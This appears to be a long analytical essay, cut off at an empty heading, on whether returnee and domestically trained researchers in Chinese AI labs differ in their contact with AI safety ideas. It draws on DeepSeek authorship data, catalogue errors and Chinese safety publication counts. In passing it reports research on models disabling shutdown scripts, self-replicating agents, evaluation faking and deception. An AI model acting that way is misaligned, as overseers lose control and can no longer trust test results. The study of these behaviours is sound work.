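# Foreign-trained and domestically trained researchers in Chinese AI labs: their contact with AI safety ideas

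## Training abroad, contact with safety ideas, and why the two might be linked

Some researchers in Chinese AI labs took a degree or a research job abroad before moving home, while others studied and worked only in China. Research on the severe risks of advanced AI developed largely outside China. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on three senior figures, the people who do this research are concentrated in the United States and Britain, with some in Canada and the rest of Europe. A natural guess is that Chinese researchers who lived in those countries met the ideas there and brought them home, and that a lab with many such researchers will worry more about the risks. The guess is also tempting because outsiders can find out where a lab's staff studied far more easily than what they think.

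The best-known example of a possible link is Andrew Yao, who was born in China, spent thirty years at American universities, won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and returned in 2004 to Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2023, according to Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Yao co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and joined the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists. Sheehan dates Yao's first public remarks on the subject to about 2020, sixteen years after his return. The present argument about large AI models did not exist before 2004, so he probably did not pick it up in American departments. His years abroad may well have brought him the friends and standing that later got him invited, which is a different mechanism from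 training.

### Who counts as a returnee

A returnee is a Chinese researcher who earned a degree or held a research job abroad and now works in China. A domestically trained researcher has studied and worked only at institutions in mainland China. A short-stay visitor has been abroad only once, for about a year or less.

Three invented careers show why it is hard to sort researchers into foreign-trained and domestically trained. Lin takes her first degree in Hefei and her doctorate in Illinois, then joins a lab in Beijing. She is a returnee by any definition, although most of her education was in China. Zhao takes all his degrees in Hangzhou but spends an exchange year in Toronto, so a database of university affiliations may well put him in the same category as Lin. Qiu has a Chinese doctorate and works for a Chinese internet company, which posts her to its California office for three years.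 She is a returnee because she held a research job abroad, but she worked for a Chinese employer throughout, quite possibly under a Chinese manager and with meetings in Chinese. If safety ideas spread through meetups and flatmates, she may have heard more of them in California than Lin did in Illinois, but if they spread only through supervisors and coursework, she would have had no contact with them there.

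Real careers are also hard to classify. According to Logogram, Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, helped set up Tsinghua's AI group in 1978 and spent two years at the University of Illinois in connection with that work. Two years is too long to count as a short stay, and whether it was a "research job" is a matter of judgment.

Scholars of Chinese science define returnees differently, so their counts differ. In the study that Stanford SCCEI summarises in *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a returnee is an ethnically Chinese scientist, judged by name, whose affiliation shifts from overseas to China. An analysis reported by Physics World counted authors who first published in China, then moved abroad, then came back. If Lin published nothing before she left, she would be a returnee under the first definition but not the second. VoxChina's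 *Returnees and Innovation*, on Chinese listed companies, separates people who studied abroad from people who worked there, which would put Lin and Qiu in different groups. The short-stay category is included because of DeepSeek, where Johnston and Zegart found, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, that 63% of the contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

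### What *anquan* covers

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, and readers have to infer the meaning from context. Sheehan and some other analysts therefore write "safety/security" where the original is ambiguous. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, translates the word both ways on the title page of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), where *anquan* becomes "Safety" in the document's English name and part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's. The *anquan* risks listed in the framework include illegal output, poisoned training data, foreign states cutting off the supply of chips, AI agents that autonomously attack computer networks, and models that disable the script meant to shut them down.

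Translators have used both "safety" and "security". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a think-tank white paper uses "security" in a passage that runs from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, where most English speakers would expect "safety". English usage is also inconsistent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) documents that policy and technical writers often swap the two terms. The International AI Safety Report counts malicious use under safety.

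A Chinese engineer who says her lab takes *anquan* seriously could mean safety or security, since the word covers both, and a visitor can't tell which from that remark alone.

Chinese AI regulation has so far focused mainly on content safety, which means keeping a model's output within legal and political limits. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) describes standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released in March 2025. Developers must guard against 31 listed risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. Companies must file a model with the regulator before they can legally launch it.

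Frontier AI safety is work on severe risks from the most capable systems, such as loss of human control or help with building weapons. The content bank is a poor measure of these risks, because a model could pass every question and still help a competent chemist make a nerve agent, or fail the questions on Taiwan and be otherwise harmless.

Analysts disagree about how far the second concern has spread among Chinese companies. Seventeen of them signed a pledge on AI safety in December 2024, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw it as evidence of a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and Western developers on safeguards. The China Media Project replies that ten of the seventeen had also contributed to the content standards, and that Zhipu AI, which regularly attends international safety meetings, has a model that denied Taiwan ever had a "democratization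 process". This is good evidence of how the filing rules affect a chatbot. But a company can censor its model and also worry about losing control of it, so this is weak evidence about whether Zhipu's engineers have that worry.

Official Chinese work on AI safety has widened to include loss of control. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), traces the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese safety framework to September 2024. The regulator sharpened the scenario in a new version a year later, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also sees growing concern in that version about abuse of open-source models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 a state-affiliated testing body, which had previously examined content, adversarial attacks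 and applications, gave frontier risks significantly more weight in its benchmark. A student who has never left China can now read about AI systems that resist shutdown in a Chinese-language government standards document, which was not possible in 2020. This bears directly on whether training abroad still matters for contact with safety ideas.

### Four links from a degree to a lab's conduct

Inferring a lab's attitude to risk from where its staff studied assumes that training abroad leads to contact with frontier safety ideas, that this contact shapes a person's view of the risk, that personal views add up to a view the lab shares, and that the shared view governs what the lab does. Each assumption is plausible, but there is a serious alternative to each.

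Researchers can come into contact with AI safety ideas through reading, courses, colleagues and conferences. A doctoral student in Berkeley or Oxford can hardly avoid hearing the arguments, but they are also online, mostly in English, which Chinese AI researchers read for their work. Logogram describes the younger researchers as "amply plugged into 'the discourse' on X". Zhou Bowen, an older researcher who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, spent over a decade at IBM in the United States. He argues that safety should advance in step with capability, and illustrates this with a 45-degree line. He introduced the image soon after METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, published a similar graph in an influential blog post. Logogram suggests that he may have got it there. If so, he took his best-known safety idea from a website years after leaving IBM, and a colleague with no foreign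 experience could have done the same.

A person can read widely about loss of control and still find the idea silly, so contact with safety ideas does not imply agreement. A person's risk view matters at a later stage. It covers how likely and how serious they think the harm is, and who they think should prevent it. The hypothesis is that contact raises concern. The competing explanation is a selection effect, meaning that the groups differed before some students went abroad. Students who already worry about AI may seek out foreign supervisors who share the worry.

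Selection also affects who returns to China. Stanford SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program* compares scientists who accepted a Chinese offer to return with those who refused one. The refusers published more (2.93 papers a year against 2.39), and 89% of them held faculty posts overseas, against 14% of those who accepted. These figures don't measure fear of AI, but they make it hard to treat returnees as a random sample of the people who left. If the Chinese students most worried about AI take safety jobs in London or San Francisco, those who return will be less worried than the average emigrant.

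Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety and governance research group in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA (*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026) that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. If he is right, a questionnaire that asks only how likely catastrophe is could find no gap between returnees and other researchers, and miss a real disagreement about remedies.

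If a lab has enough returnees, the opinions they brought home might become common there, because colleagues talk and managers hire people they find sensible. But returnees differ from their colleagues in age, rank and job as well as in schooling. *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) found that DeepSeek researchers with any American affiliation were the most accomplished cohort in the pool. Comparing returnees with the rest is therefore partly comparing established scientists with newer ones, and established scientists are asked more often for their views on the future of humanity. Similarly, someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities will know the safety literature better than someone who tunes code for Huawei chips, wherever either of them studied. One returnee who runs a lab may also influence its views more than fifty who are ordinary employees,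 so it helps that VoxChina separates managers and board members from other staff.

The link from shared views to conduct looks the weakest of the four. Managers, markets and the state all influence what a lab tests, publishes, delays and funds. After the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) reported in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and already find the existing rules a burden. Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave labs with less computing power for testing. These pressures apply wherever a lab's researchers trained. Even when a lab's conduct changes, the change alone doesn't show what caused it. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance had a new safety department, a month after TC260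 published its latest framework. Staff concern about safety could explain the timing, but so could an effort to comply with the framework.

Even if all four links hold, the overall connection between foreign training and lab conduct may be weak. Suppose, for illustration, that each link is a correlation of 0.5, which is strong by the standards of social science, and that nothing else connects the two. The correlation between foreign training and lab conduct is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06. A researcher would need something like two thousand labs to detect a correlation that small with the usual statistical confidence, and only seventeen companies signed the 2024 pledge. The calculation is crude, because the later links concern labs rather than individuals, and averaging over many people can strengthen a pattern or weaken it. It is still a reason to test the links one at a time,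 starting with those that concern individuals.

### The study that would settle it

For a convincing study, researchers would recruit several thousand computer science students at Chinese universities before any of them went abroad, and ask what they had read about AI risk and what they thought of it. They would repeat the questions after the students finished their doctorates and again once they had jobs. The study would cover several labs and compare foreign-trained and domestically trained people of the same age in the same role.

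Surveying students before any of them go abroad helps separate the effect of foreign training from differences that already existed. Suppose that, on a 0-to-100 scale of concern about AI safety, students who later go abroad start at 40 and end at 60, while those who stay start at 30 and end at 45. With only the final survey, a researcher would find a 15-point gap and might attribute all of it to foreign training, even though 10 points were there at the start. Going abroad accounts for the other 5, provided that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A good way to check that assumption would be to look at students who won a place abroad but could not get a visa, since they otherwise resemble those who went.

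A survey question about *anquan* would mix opinions on censorship with opinions on AI escaping human control, so interviewers would have to describe specific events, such as a model disabling its own shutdown command or helping a stranger culture a virus. They would also have to promise anonymity and keep that promise, because Logogram observes that savvy people in China generally refrain from voicing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines. This caution may lead respondents to overstate their worry about AI as well as understate it, since Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

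To test the lab-level links, the same team would need years of records on who ran each lab, whom it hired, and what it spent on safety tests. The team could then check whether a lab's conduct changed after its staff changed or only after the rules changed.

Nobody appears to have run such a study on Chinese AI researchers. Existing career records, publications, surveys, interviews, dialogues and lab comparisons only approximate one. Each covers one or two of the links between training abroad and contact with safety ideas, usually at a single point in time and with no survey of the researchers before they left.

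## Career records: how many lab researchers have trained abroad

DeepSeek seems to be the only Chinese AI lab whose contributors' careers anyone has publicly counted. The Hangzhou company names contributors on its technical papers, sometimes nearly two hundred at a time. Johnston and Zegart, of Stanford University and its Hoover Institution, looked up each person's publishing history in early 2025 and repeated the exercise in 2026 with two more papers. Both times, a little over half of the authors with usable records had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions.

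### Two counts of one company

The 2025 count covered five papers with 223 authors. Johnston and Zegart looked up each author in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work whose author profiles include the institutions listed under the author's name on each paper. They found profiles for 211 people and at least one institution for 201. They then used scripts to put each person's institutions in date order, which gave a path such as China → USA → China. For the Hoover Institution update of June 2026, they added DeepSeek's papers from December 2025 and April 2026, which brought the total to 356 authors.

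| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with a known institution | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At least one American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Foreign institutions, but no American one | 41 (20%) | 46 (17%) |

The percentages are shares of the authors with a known institution, and the last row comes from subtraction.

The China-only share barely changed, but the number of people with no known institution rose from 22 to 85, or from 10% of the pool to 24%. If all 85 had been abroad, the China-only share of the whole pool in 2026 would be 41% (145 of 356). If none had, it would be 65% (230 of 356). Neither extreme is likely. In 2025 Johnston and Zegart examined the ten people who had a profile but no institution, found that they averaged 4.4 publications and 8.6 citations, and inferred that they were junior researchers.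 Junior researchers have had less time to go abroad, so the true share is probably in the upper half of the 41% to 65% range. This is uncertain, though, because someone who had just finished a taught master's course in London would also have no known institution.

Of the 49 American-affiliated authors in 2025, 31 (63%) had just one year in the United States, nine had two to four years, and nine had five or more. So 18 out of 201 authors, or 9%, had more than one year there. A "year" here means a calendar year in which a paper carried an American address. A doctoral student who spent five years in Texas but published in only one of them would be counted as having one year there, and so would someone who never left Beijing but held a courtesy title at an American university.

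Johnston and Zegart don't give lengths of stay for the 41 authors who had been abroad but not to America. If all 41 stayed long enough to count as returnees, the total would be 59 out of 201, or 29%. If none did, only the 18 with longer American stays would count, or 9%. Some of the one-year stays may have been for master's degrees, which would raise both figures. If every record were accurate, returnees would make up very roughly 10% to 30% of the authors.

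In Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), Johnston and Zegart wrote that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers they studied "never left China for schooling or work". Their OpenAlex data can't establish that, because it shows time abroad only when a researcher publishes a paper with a foreign affiliation, and an exchange year or a taught master's usually produces no paper.

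### Two researchers called Zhenda Xie

A more serious problem is that some of the foreign careers in the data probably belong to other people. OpenAlex uses software to work out which papers come from the same author. According to OpenAlex's *Disambiguation*, the software compares names, co-authors, institutions, topics and citation patterns, as well as the author's ORCID (a personal identifier that researchers register for themselves) if there is one. The software can mistakenly split one person's papers over several profiles or merge several people into one.

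Zhenda Xie is one of the 31 people who contributed to all five papers, a group Johnston and Zegart call the Key Team. They also count him among the nine authors with at least five years in America, and credit him with eight years across UCLA and Optica, a learned society for optics. Xie's home page lists a first degree from the University of Science and Technology of China in 2018, a doctorate from Tsinghua in 2023, and an internship at Microsoft Research Asia in between. Those dates leave no room for eight years in Los Angeles. There is very likely another Zhenda Xie who works on optics. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2023 paper on sending quantum encryption keys by drone alongside the DeepSeek researcher's papers on computer vision. LLMpeople, an online atlas of people behind AI model reports, lists him as an assistant professor at Brown University with a doctorate from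 Santa Cruz.

The career record of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has a similar problem. Johnston and Zegart put "Wenfeng Liang" in a small group of authors who moved back and forth between China and the United States several times. *DeepSeek and AI Innovation* (Allen, 2025) says Liang was educated in China, with bachelor's and master's degrees in engineering from Zhejiang University. He could still have worked in the United States afterwards, but Allen was looking for such links, and it would be odd for him to miss repeated moves by the company's best-known person.

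Johnston and Zegart also class Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang as having moved from China to the United States and stayed. Both are Key Team members, so they contributed to all the papers. They could have done so from the United States, and Peiyi Wang's record lists Boston College, but it is simpler to suppose that OpenAlex attached someone else's affiliation.

According to the 2025 paper, eight Key Team members had an American affiliation at some point. The text names all eight: these four, plus Daya Guo, Jiashi Li, Qihao Zhu and Zhihong Shao. So half of the American records in the best-documented part of the sample are wrong or doubtful. Eight people is a small, non-random sample, but if half of all 49 American records were wrong, about 25 of the 201 authors would have real American experience, or 12% instead of 24%.

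Other entries look strange for an AI company. Jiashi Li is listed at Hoshi University, a pharmacy school in Tokyo, and Dejian Yang at the British arm of Pharmaron, which does contract research for drug companies. About a dozen of the 65 American institutions in the data are hospitals, medical schools or drug and health companies, among them Pfizer, Amgen, Boston Children's Hospital and the MD Anderson Cancer Center. Some of these entries may be genuine. DeepSeek credits data annotators on its papers, and it might hire former hospital workers to help its chatbot handle medical questions. Even so, working in a foreign hospital is not what people usually mean by training abroad when they ask whether returnees brought home ideas about AI risk.

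The list of 65 also includes ORCID and Creative Commons. ORCID issues the identifiers that often appear beside authors' names, and Creative Commons writes the copyright licences printed on open-access papers, so the software may have mistaken small print for an employer. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* describes related matching errors. If an organisation is missing from the registry that OpenAlex uses, the software may match it to the closest name. In one case it linked a division of a Japanese engineering firm to a Chinese entity on an American trade blacklist. "Graduate School USA", a training provider in Washington that also appears on the DeepSeek list, could easily have come from somebody writing "Graduate School" before the name of a Chinese university.

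The career records also look inconsistent. Four authors in 2025 had no Chinese institution on record, and Johnston and Zegart concluded that they had never studied or worked in China. Yet all four had contributed to papers by a Chinese company.

### How often the catalogue gets names wrong

Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, tested OpenAlex on 900 scholars in China who had published in leading journals. They used language models with web search to establish which papers each scholar had written, then compared the results with the OpenAlex profiles. OpenAlex had split 87 of the scholars over more than one profile. Precision, the share of papers on a profile that belong to that person, was "not high" in China, the United States or Europe. Under "Zhang, Zhiguo" they found three unrelated sets of institutions, which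 probably belong to three people. Such mix-ups are especially likely with Chinese names because different characters can have the same spelling in pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in the Latin alphabet, and short names are often identical. The exact rates should be treated with some caution because the paper is a preprint and language models produced the paper lists used for comparison.

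The 2025 count may also contain errors from OpenAlex's author matching. In October 2024, Priem (2024), in *recent bugs in name disambiguation*, told OpenAlex users that a new link with ORCID had introduced such errors, partly because an ORCID profile lists a person's papers but doesn't identify which of each paper's listed authors that person is. He expected a fix in January, and Johnston and Zegart collected their data in February, so the fix may have arrived in time. Similar problems remained in May 2026, when Rodrigues Lucca (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, reported cases of different people sharing one author ID.

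The Key Team figures are the clearest sign that the data are unstable. In 2025, 28 of the team's 31 members had known institutions, and 14 of those were China-only. The 2026 update again counted 31 members, now defined as the people who had contributed to all seven papers. Anyone who contributed to all seven also contributed to the original five, so they must be the same 31 people. But only ten were now China-only. At least four people would have had to acquire a foreign affiliation in a little over a year, while working on DeepSeek's models. It seems more likely that OpenAlex rearranged their profiles, though one or two may have made short visits abroad. The team's starting median citation count also changed, from 501 in the 2025 paper to "roughly 700" when Johnston and Zegart looked back a year later.

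### Which way the errors push

Wrongly merging two researchers' profiles can add institutions where one of them never worked. A single misattributed paper from Ohio would remove a lifelong Hangzhou resident from the China-only group, so these mergers make the share of returnees look too high. The share looks too low when one researcher's papers are split across several profiles or when a degree earned abroad produced no papers, because both hide time spent abroad.

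Write *p* for the true share of authors who have never studied or worked abroad, *f* for the chance that bad matching gives such a person a foreign address, and *m* for the chance that OpenAlex misses a real stay abroad. The share of authors who look China-only is then:

*p* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *m*

The 2026 figure of 53.5% is compatible with quite different values of *p*, the true share. If *f* is 20% and *m* is 10%, *p* is 62%. If the two error rates are swapped, *p* is 48%.

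The Key Team gives a rough idea of *f*. In 2025, 14 members appeared to be China-only. Xie and Liang probably belonged with them, which would make *f* 2 out of 16, or 13%. If Jiashi Li, Dejian Yang and the two Wangs did too, *f* would be 6 out of 20, or 30%. Estimating *m* requires reading CVs to find degrees that left no trace in publications.

Allen looked up the education of 31 people, a different group from the Key Team. He took the "core contributors" on DeepSeek's papers and added people whom the papers mark as having left. He searched for their personal sites and their GitHub, LinkedIn and Google Scholar pages, and found the education of 22. Two of the 22 (9%) had foreign doctorates, Zizheng Pan from Monash University in Australia and Xingchao Liu from the University of Texas at Austin. Another had a graduate degree from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which Allen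 counts as Chinese, and one more had been a visiting student at Stanford. Depending on the nine people whose education he couldn't find, the share with foreign degrees among all 31 could be as low as 6% or as high as 35%.

Every core contributor to R1 whom Allen could trace had earned all their degrees in China. Johnston and Zegart list foreign affiliations for at least four core contributors: Guo, Yang, Zhu and Shao. Allen may not have traced all four, and he counted only degrees, so his table would not show a semester at Carnegie Mellon or a job with Microsoft in Britain. Both results could therefore be right, in which case much of DeepSeek's foreign experience consists of visits and internships. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, has said of the team behind V2, a model from May 2024, that "they are all local". Allen's search mostly supports this claim, though Liang has reasons to make it because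 he is recruiting on Chinese campuses.

The Hoover data also includes many people who are not researchers. The paper on V3, DeepSeek's main model of December 2024, has 197 authors: 148 in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation, 17 in business and compliance, and two in a mixture of roles. Nearly all of the Key Team were in research and engineering, but Johnston and Zegart don't separate the other authors' careers by role. Allen quotes an outside estimate from January 2025 that DeepSeek had about 150 employees. If that estimate is close, the pool of 223 authors must include many interns and former staff.

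My guess is that a tenth to a quarter of DeepSeek's researchers are returnees, though any estimate from this evidence is very uncertain. The OpenAlex figures give 9% to 29%, but false matches have probably inflated them, and Allen's smaller, more careful sample is near the bottom of the range.

DeepSeek has so few returnees that a difference in attitudes there would be hard to detect even if everyone answered a questionnaire. If the 18 authors with more than one year in America and the 111 with only Chinese institutions were all asked whether loss of control over AI is a serious risk, the two groups' answers would have to differ by about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant by the usual test. Wrong labels would make a difference even harder to detect. If 60% of real returnees and 40% of everyone else said yes, but half of the people labelled as returnees had never left China,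 50% of the labelled group would say yes, and a real gap of 20 points would look like one of 10.

### Foreign contact inside China

Correctly classifying researchers by where they trained also doesn't establish how much foreign influence they have had. Xie belongs in the domestically trained group, because the years at UCLA on his record were somebody else's. But he spent five years as an intern at Microsoft Research Asia, and his doctoral supervisor, Baining Guo, is a Microsoft scientist with a doctorate from Cornell. If ideas about AI risk spread through supervisors and colleagues, a student like Xie could have met them without leaving China. It is unclear, though, whether anybody in a computer vision group at Microsoft was discussing loss of control in 2019.

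Allen expected this kind of second-hand training to be common but found less of it. He identified 13 advisers and mentors of DeepSeek researchers. Eight had earned all their degrees in China. The other five had doctorates from Tokyo, Cornell, Singapore, Irvine and Stanford, and two of those five teach at American universities. The list includes only people whom DeepSeek researchers happened to mention online, but it suggests that a large part of the company now has no foreign degree and trained under advisers who have none either.

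### The other labs and the people who stayed in America

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot, MiniMax or Z.ai. DeepSeek may not be representative of them, because Liang has deliberately hired locally. Allen cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek regularly holds recruitment events at Peking University and Zhejiang University. Labs with a founder who studied in America, such as Moonshot, may recruit through different networks and have more returnees. A count of staff at these labs based on OpenAlex alone would have the same problem with names.

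Researchers' moves between China and the United States are easier to study from the American side. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) sampled 675 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a major AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

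Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies (one was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot), two took leading AI roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at top universities. So perhaps half of an already small group went into industry. A lab could have a returnee at the top and very few among its ordinary researchers.

The sample leaves out anyone who returned to China before 2019, as well as students who returned right after finishing a doctorate in 2022. It is better evidence about established researchers than about the many people in their twenties who work in Chinese labs. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, about 90% of Chinese students who came to America for a doctorate have historically stayed long term, so 87 out of 100 roughly matches the old pattern. That is a little surprising after several years of visa trouble and espionage cases.

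The share of researchers who leave China in the first place seems to have changed more. In the 2019 sample, 56% of the authors with a Chinese first degree were at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. When the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, repeated its study with authors from NeurIPS 2022, researchers of Chinese origin had grown from 29% of the authors to nearly half. The share of all authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. Sheehan and Zhuang take this as a sign that more top researchers are staying in China, though they point out that the 2022 study has no figure for the proportion who do. If they are right, the domestically trained part of the workforce is growing quickly, and returnees will become a smaller share of the whole unless more people come back.

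More researchers may well be returning to China. *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that thousands of Chinese researchers across all academic fields are leaving the US, and that the trend has accelerated since the 2010s. In AI, the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026 that headhunters from Beijing were trying to recruit Chinese-born staff at Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to a summary in Financial Radars' *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026). Those staff may not move, but even twenty arrivals would be noticeable in a lab of a few hundred researchers.

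At least part of the apparent influx in the DeepSeek figures probably comes from changes in OpenAlex. Between the two counts, the number of authors with a known institution rose by 70. Authors with an American institution accounted for 31 of these, or 44% of the increase, compared with 24% of the original pool. But the Key Team also shifted away from China-only careers over the same period, even though it gained no new members.

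## Publications and conferences: how safety research reaches people who stayed in China

A little over half of the DeepSeek authors with usable records had published only from Chinese institutions, so they probably learned what they know about frontier AI safety in China. They now have much more domestic research to learn from, as Chinese researchers went from publishing a handful of papers a month on the subject in 2023 to fifty or sixty a month by the middle of 2026.

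### How a paper gets into the count

These figures come from Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety papers. Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported an average of 6 papers a month for the seven months from April 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the next six. The mid-2026 figure of 50 to 60 comes from *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in which the host, Nathan Labenz, describes a two-week trip and goes through Concordia's newer data. He guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month.

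The episode's notes describe a "more-than-tenfold" rise in Chinese papers, from a couple a month in 2023. Concordia's own 2024 figures show a slightly smaller increase, with output up eight to ten times since mid-2023 and three to four times since the spring of 2024.

Concordia collects preprints and published papers to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It includes only work on frontier models, which it defines as large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research. This rule keeps the dataset clean but leaves out a lot of safety work on smaller models. If a group had spent years finding ways to fool small image classifiers, none of its papers would have counted until it tried the same methods on a large language model. Some of the growth since 2023 presumably comes from researchers who kept their existing interests but began testing frontier models.

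The papers also vary widely in how much contact with safety ideas they imply. A benchmark from Tianjin University tests language models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness", and it is hard to see how anyone could have written it without knowing the argument about loss of control. But Concordia also counts watermarking and deepfake detection as safety research, and an engineer can do good work on either without having heard that argument. FLAMES, a test from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, combines standard questions about harmful output with questions about Chinese values such as harmony, which brings it close to content safety. More recent topics involve more severe risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* lists papers on safe protein models and on measuring the risk that AI agents copy themselves.

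The count measures reasonably well how easily a Chinese student can come across the field. It is a poor guide to how many people worry about safety, since someone may write about deceptive models because the topic is new and conferences accept papers on it.

### The groups behind the papers

To find the main research groups, Concordia looked at the last two or three names on each paper, since senior researchers who guided the work are usually listed last. It called a group "key" if at least one member held such a position on three or more papers. This rule can miss research spread across many senior researchers. A group qualifies if one professor is listed last on three watermarking papers, but no group qualifies if ten students each write one paper on AI deception under ten different professors.

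Concordia counted 11 key groups in May 2024, down from 13 the previous October. It had dropped five for publishing too little, merged two at Tsinghua whose safety work Huang Minlie led, and added four. The count fell because Concordia applied a stricter rule, even though output was rising. Three or four times as many papers now appear each month, so the same rule would probably give a longer list today.

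Most of the 11 groups were in universities, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai. Concordia judged their senior researchers by prizes and citations. Eight groups had someone with a best-paper award or nomination, or a place in a Stanford list of the most cited 2%. Concordia did not record where the senior researchers took their doctorates or where their students had trained. A few foreign ties are still visible, and the table lists them for six of the groups.

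| Group | Institution | Safety work in the 2024 count | Known foreign tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed lab | Questions on biological harm, chemical harm and cyberattacks | The director spent over a decade at IBM in the United States |
| Microsoft Research Asia, Societal AI | Company lab | Misuse of AI in chemistry | American owner |
| ByteDance Responsible AI | Company | Making a model forget chosen knowledge | Researchers based in the United States |
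| Shanghai Jiao Tong, AI Security Lab | University | Risks of AI agents in science | A professor wrote with an international team |
| Fudan NLP | University | Teaching AI agents social norms | None given |
| Peking University, Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab | University | Reading a model's "beliefs" from its internal activity | None given |

A group marked "None given" may still have returnees. Finding out would require searching the CVs of its professors and students, a search like the one Allen did for DeepSeek.

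Concordia left ByteDance off its map of safety research in China because the people who did the company's safety research lived in America. Many of them may have been Chinese graduates who went abroad and stayed, which would make them neither returnees nor domestically trained. ByteDance's 2024 papers therefore don't show what its engineers in Beijing were reading.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory matters most here because of its size. It accounts for roughly one in ten papers in the database, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. If that share holds for recent months, the laboratory now publishes five or six safety papers a month, about as many as all of China did in mid-2023. Its director, Zhou Bowen, is a returnee. It also trains its own models, the InternLM family, so at least some of its safety researchers work in the same building as people who build large systems.

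### Reading

Before ChatGPT was released, Chinese readers could already learn about AI safety from influential Chinese computer scientists. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists on the committee that advises Beijing on AI strategy, published an article with colleagues on the risks of AGI. It summarised possible approaches to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend, and drew on *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that brought the risk to a wide public.

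There is more exchange through technical papers. Labenz describes several Chinese papers that he considers near one-to-one counterparts of Western work. One from December 2024 claims that AI systems can already copy themselves, a topic that Palisade Research has studied in the United States. *Evaluation Faking* examines whether models behave better when they can tell they are being tested, a question researchers at Anthropic have also asked. A third paper measures deception, the speciality of Apollo Research in London.

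Similar work is weak evidence that one team read the other's, though, because people who build the same technology run into the same problems. At an event near Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), Labenz saw slides about "mixture of experts" models, which have many sub-networks but use only a few at a time. The speaker proposed confining hazardous knowledge to particular experts so that an operator could switch them off. The American firm AE Studio had published a very similar idea with Anthropic that same month. The podcast's notes treat the Chinese version as an independent discovery, and it may be one. But *Gradient Routing*, which the American method built on, had been public since October 2024, and the Chinese team could easily have read it.

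Citations and acknowledgements are better evidence that researchers in China have read foreign safety work, wherever they studied. *R²AI*, a September 2025 paper with Zhou Bowen as its last author, cites the "Guaranteed Safe AI" agenda of the British-based researcher David Dalrymple and colleagues in its opening paragraph. When Tsinghua University opened an AI safety hub in July 2026, the slides showed the logos of Apollo, Palisade, METR, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute as earlier work and inspiration.

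Chinese-language material sometimes presents AI risk differently from what a student would hear in California. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority for governance, because it thought the event unlikely in the near term. A student who first encounters the idea there also gets a reason not to worry about it yet, while a returnee who first heard it over dinner in Berkeley probably heard a different estimate. A survey question about whether they had heard of the idea would not capture this difference.

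### What supervisors pass on

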